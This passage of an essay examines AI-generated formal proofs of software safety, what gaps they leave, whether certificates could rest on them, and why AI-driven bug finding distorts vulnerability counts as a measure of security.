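The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). No person will read the proofs or needs to. Kleppmann explains in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a model makes things up while writing a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step. The checker is small enough for experts to examine thoroughly.

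The main gaps are in what the statements leave out:

- They cover the parts of a library that the test programs use. An application may call other parts, or call the same parts in a way the tests do not.
- They are about single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. Most servers have x86 or Arm processors, for which the compiled code is different.
- They do not show that the program does the right thing, only that it does not fail in certain ways.

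The second gap is already narrowing. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux.

The third gap is harder to close. A logic bug makes software break a rule about how it should behave, often without crashing, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely cause failures that automated tools detect. The flaws that Anthropic's models have found in other open-source projects give a rough idea of how much a no-crash proof could miss. By a count of the public records on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), about seven in ten are memory errors. The rest include a critical flaw in the chat program Rocket.Chat that let an attacker bypass the login and gain administrator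 rights. The list is not a random sample, since Anthropic gives priority to severe flaws.

Proofs can cover logic as well if someone writes down precisely what the program should do. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published specification. Most business software lacks such an exact specification.

### Could a certificate rest on a proof?

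For some components, a certificate could rest on a machine-checked proof. Anyone can rerun the proof checker and get the same answer, so it would matter much less who chose and paid the auditor than it does for a SOC 2 report. The certifier would still have to confirm that the proved statement is one customers care about, and that the program on sale has the same cryptographic hash as the program in the proof. A hash from an outside certifier would also have let users spot the malicious LiteLLM packages.

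The certificate would have to name the version, the entry points, the size limit and the type of processor. The label "formally verified" alone would mislead buyers, just as a SOC 2 badge does when it covers only one product. The certificate would also expire with the next release, because any change to the compiled code needs a new proof. That used to make certification impractical for software that changes every month, but it may be practical now if AI can repair the old proof cheaply.

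The company's assistant would benefit from a proof that the library that opens attachments can't crash, since strangers control its input. The company might also prove that its search software never returns a passage from a folder the user can't open, whatever the language model requests. That would be a strong guarantee, but it would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the user was allowed to read the stolen text.

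No one can yet prove that a model is immune to prompt injection. Proving that it never follows instructions from an untrusted source would first require exact definitions of what counts as an instruction and what counts as following one.

### Why recorded vulnerabilities can rise as software gets safer

When researchers can't prove that software is secure, they usually count its known vulnerabilities. This measure has become much harder to interpret since AI models got good at finding old flaws.

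In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, more than anyone had reported in any single month of 2025, according to Anthropic. In April Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself. The research group Epoch AI found that 21 major organisations published more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June as in any month before the announcement.

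Most of the flaws behind the 3.5-fold rise in reported vulnerabilities over two months had presumably been there for some time, and each one that developers fix makes the product safer. Epoch AI adds that people may also be more interested in looking for bugs now. A before-and-after study of a company that adopted a secure development lifecycle in early 2026 would therefore probably show more vulnerabilities afterwards, even if the company's new code was excellent.

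Finding a flaw doesn't help until someone fixes it. Anthropic's dashboard shows how far repairs lag behind discovery, as of 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

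Only 12% of the reported flaws had a known fix. The figure was 14% in May, when Anthropic had disclosed 530 severe flaws, and Techzine reported that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. The software may be in more danger for a while, because criminals with similar tools can find the same flaws before the maintainers fix them.

Vulnerability counts also depend on how findings are recorded. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the total reported to maintainers fell between October and November because many findings were duplicates. Many flaws also never get an official identifier. Nguyen and colleagues found that security discussions in AI projects were growing far faster than formal vulnerability records. In their data, only about 1% of posts contained an obvious security keyword, but a trained classifier labelled 14% as about security. Differences between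 two AI suppliers' official records might therefore mostly reflect how well each supplier keeps records.

A better way to count flaws is to sort them by when developers wrote the code instead of when somebody found the flaw. A mistake from 2011 that surfaces in 2026 isn't evidence about a lifecycle adopted in 2025. Researchers could also run the same AI tool, with the same amount of computing time, on the last version before the lifecycle changed and the first version after it, and have people confirm the results. The tool would miss some flaws in both versions, but the search effort would be equal. Researchers could compare certified and uncertified products the same way when they can get the code.

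Even a perfect count of flaws would be a poor guide to incidents, because attackers exploit only about 5% of known vulnerabilities and need only one way in. Suppose a product has ten exploitable flaws, each with a 20% chance of letting attackers in during a year. The chance of at least one break-in is 89%. Removing five of the flaws through better development would lower that chance to 67%, a reduction of only a quarter. If each flaw gave attackers a 1% chance instead, halving the flaws would nearly halve the chance of a break-in, from 9.6% to 4.9%. By this reasoning, better code helps most in products that are already fairly hard to attack. It does little against an attacker who has a stolen password, like the people who uploaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM.
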